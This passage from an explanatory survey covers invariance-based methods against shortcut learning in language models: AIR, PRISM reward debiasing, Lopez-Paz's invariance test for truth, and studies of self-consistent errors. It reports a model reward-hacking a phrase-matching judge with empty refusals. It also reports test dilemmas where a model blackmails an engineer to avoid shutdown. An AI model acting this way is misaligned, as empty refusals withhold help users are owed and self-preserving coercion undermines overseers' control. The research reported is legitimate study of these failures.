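Averaged over the three domains, adding AIR to GRPO raised this score from 56.69% to 69.40% on familiar prompts and from 23.05% to 56.54% on new ones, compared with GRPO alone trained on the same groups of prompts. These gains, given in the paper's abstract as 12.71% and 33.49%, are in percentage points. With GSPO, a related training method, the gains were 18.7 points on familiar prompts and 24.6 on new ones.

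V-REx did the most damage in safety and moral reasoning, where feedback on open-ended answers is least reliable. It did little damage in mathematics, where a program can check most answers. This fits the explanation that a symmetric penalty sacrifices the anchors. But the new prompts came from the same three domains, so the large gain is evidence of generalisation to new wordings, not to new kinds of task.

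Equal risks also differ from the invariance condition. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions and guesses the rest. It will score 60% on the open-ended versions and 70% on the four-option versions. AIR would penalise this gap, although the model uses the same knowledge in both. Conversely, a model can have equal risks in two contexts but make quite different mistakes in each.

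Wang and colleagues also measured how far the trained models' internal vectors for variants of one task lay from their common centre. AIR reduced the average distance from 86.5 to 71.5, which they interpret as evidence that the model represents the underlying intent. But a model that gave every prompt the same vector would have a distance of 0, so the measurement would be more convincing alongside evidence that the vectors for different tasks stayed apart.

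Another of their experiments resembles the example of the model that always refuses. They replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a text search that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". With GRPO alone, the model earned nearly full reward, but a proper judge rated its answers poorly. With AIR, it also earned high reward from the text search, and the proper judge rated its answers much better. The anchors apparently supplied information that the faulty reward lacked, but it is less clear how, because the penalty compares only average rewards. If both averages are high, the penalty is small whether or not the refusals are empty, so most of the benefit may come from earlier in training.

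### Reward models that prefer long answers

The judge can itself rely on spurious features. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A language model then trains to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The usual reward model assumes that

P(y_w is preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

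where x is the prompt, r is the reward, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If people chose the longer response in most training pairs, the reward model can learn to reward length. The language model will then learn to write long answers, including to questions that need only a sentence.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM to deal with several such shortcuts at once. It measures length and variety of vocabulary by counting, and uses GPT-4o to rate less concrete features such as flattery from 0 to 10. It then trains the reward model with the loss

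−average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between r and each shortcut)

K measures how similar the two responses are in their shortcut features, from close to 0 when they are very different to 1 when they are identical. Subtracting λ₁K requires a larger difference in reward between similar responses, so the reward model learns a little more from pairs that length or flattery can't distinguish. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments. At that value, a similar pair has at most about 11% more influence on the gradient than it would with K = 0. The second term acts more directly by penalising any correlation between the rewards and the shortcuts within a batch of examples.

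PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons unlike the training data. The next-best method scored 87.0%, and an ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6%. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in content and style, PRISM scored 71.0% and the runner-up 70.1%. Ye and colleagues give no margins of error, so leads of less than a point are weak evidence. PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, whereas those of an ordinary reward model correlated strongly with length. PRISM trains for low correlations, but the fact that they stayed low on new data is still informative.

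PRISM did less well on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, getting 46.9% right. That placed it sixth of thirteen models and below the 50% expected from guessing. Something in those responses was evidently still biasing its choices.

PRISM doesn't test the invariance condition, because it has no environments. Its training data came from eight collections of preferences that could have served as environments, but PRISM pools them. Zero correlation is closer to the fairness criterion of independence, and it can remove useful information. If good answers to difficult questions tend to be longer, even a perfect reward correlates with length. The features PRISM extracts also include helpfulness, so the loss, taken literally, discourages the reward model from giving higher rewards to more helpful responses, which would work against sufficiency.

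The user also has to know the shortcuts in advance. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest automatic detection as future work. The user specifies which features should not matter, instead of labelling each example with the environment it came from.

### Truth and likelihood

Lopez-Paz applies the idea of invariance to what language models learn. Training mainly uses maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to give high probability to the text in its training data. He argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning a lottery, and a falsehood becomes probable if enough documents repeat it.

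Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer. In relativity, for example, the length of an object depends on how fast the observer is moving, but the space-time interval between two events doesn't. Lopez-Paz similarly proposes judging a statement by whether it holds across environments rather than by its probability in one distribution.

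Lopez-Paz imagines a source that contains the statement "Berlin is the capital of France" a million times, and nine others that each contain "Paris is the capital of France" a thousand times. In the pooled text, Berlin has a probability of 99%. If each source is treated as a separate environment, nine of the ten support Paris. Neither answer is strictly invariant, because the sources disagree. The example works only if the sources are independent and invariance is a matter of degree, as Lopez-Paz accepts. It also depends on what counts as a source, and he says that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

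He then sketches a test that a language model could run when it receives a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives.
3. Ask it what is invariant across the answers, and use that as the final answer.
4. Optionally, train the model on the question and the final answer.

For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers from these perspectives have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Self-consistency, an established method, instead samples many answers to one fixed prompt and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz also warns that too many perspectives can leave only an empty statement, which is another case of invariance without sufficiency.

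Lopez-Paz thinks this might succeed where IRM struggled because a language model can write out its reasoning. When a classifier outputs "waterbird", we can't tell from the label whether it used the bird or the background. A language model might write that it can't identify the bird but there is water in the image, so the bird must be a waterbird. This exposes the shortcut, as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Lopez-Paz only sketches the proposal and gives no experimental results.

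The strongest objection is that a widely repeated falsehood can also be invariant. If nearly all the training text contains the same myth, the model may repeat it whether prompted to answer as a doctor, a historian or a sceptic. In the terms used for graphs, the myth behaves like a stable-environmental feature, since none of the available environments shows it to be false. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of one model aren't independent sources, so they can reveal the effects of framing but not errors shared by the whole training corpus. Finding those errors requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

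Repeated errors are a problem in practice. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen more answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A detector that looks for variation between answers did no better than chance on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse. This is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. But detectors that used other signals, including the model's internal vectors, also did worse on these errors than on others. All the samples used the same prompt, so the study doesn't test Lopez-Paz's procedure. Changing the perspective might expose some of these errors.

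Using a second model looks more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap may be low partly because Llama3.1-70B is much larger and probably knows more. Tan and colleagues also trained detectors on the internal vectors of a second model as it read the first model's answer. The table gives their results for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

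| Second model | Same family as the first? | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | no | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | no | 0.879 |

Choosing a second model from a different family helped slightly, but its size made more difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than its independence. Models from different companies can also share errors if they were trained on the same web pages, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

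### Training on cases like the test

A language model can also learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their results are relevant to the gap between training environments and all environments, though the paper doesn't use the invariance framework.

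Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. In terms of the principle, the training cases may have shared features that were enough to produce good behaviour on the test but didn't carry over to other situations.

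A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of the audits. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues made their training environments more varied by adding more complex instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Performance on the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster.

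Greater variety fits the invariance explanation but can't account for the whole effect. To make the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, barely below the original 22%, though the situations differed just as much from the test. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of environments.
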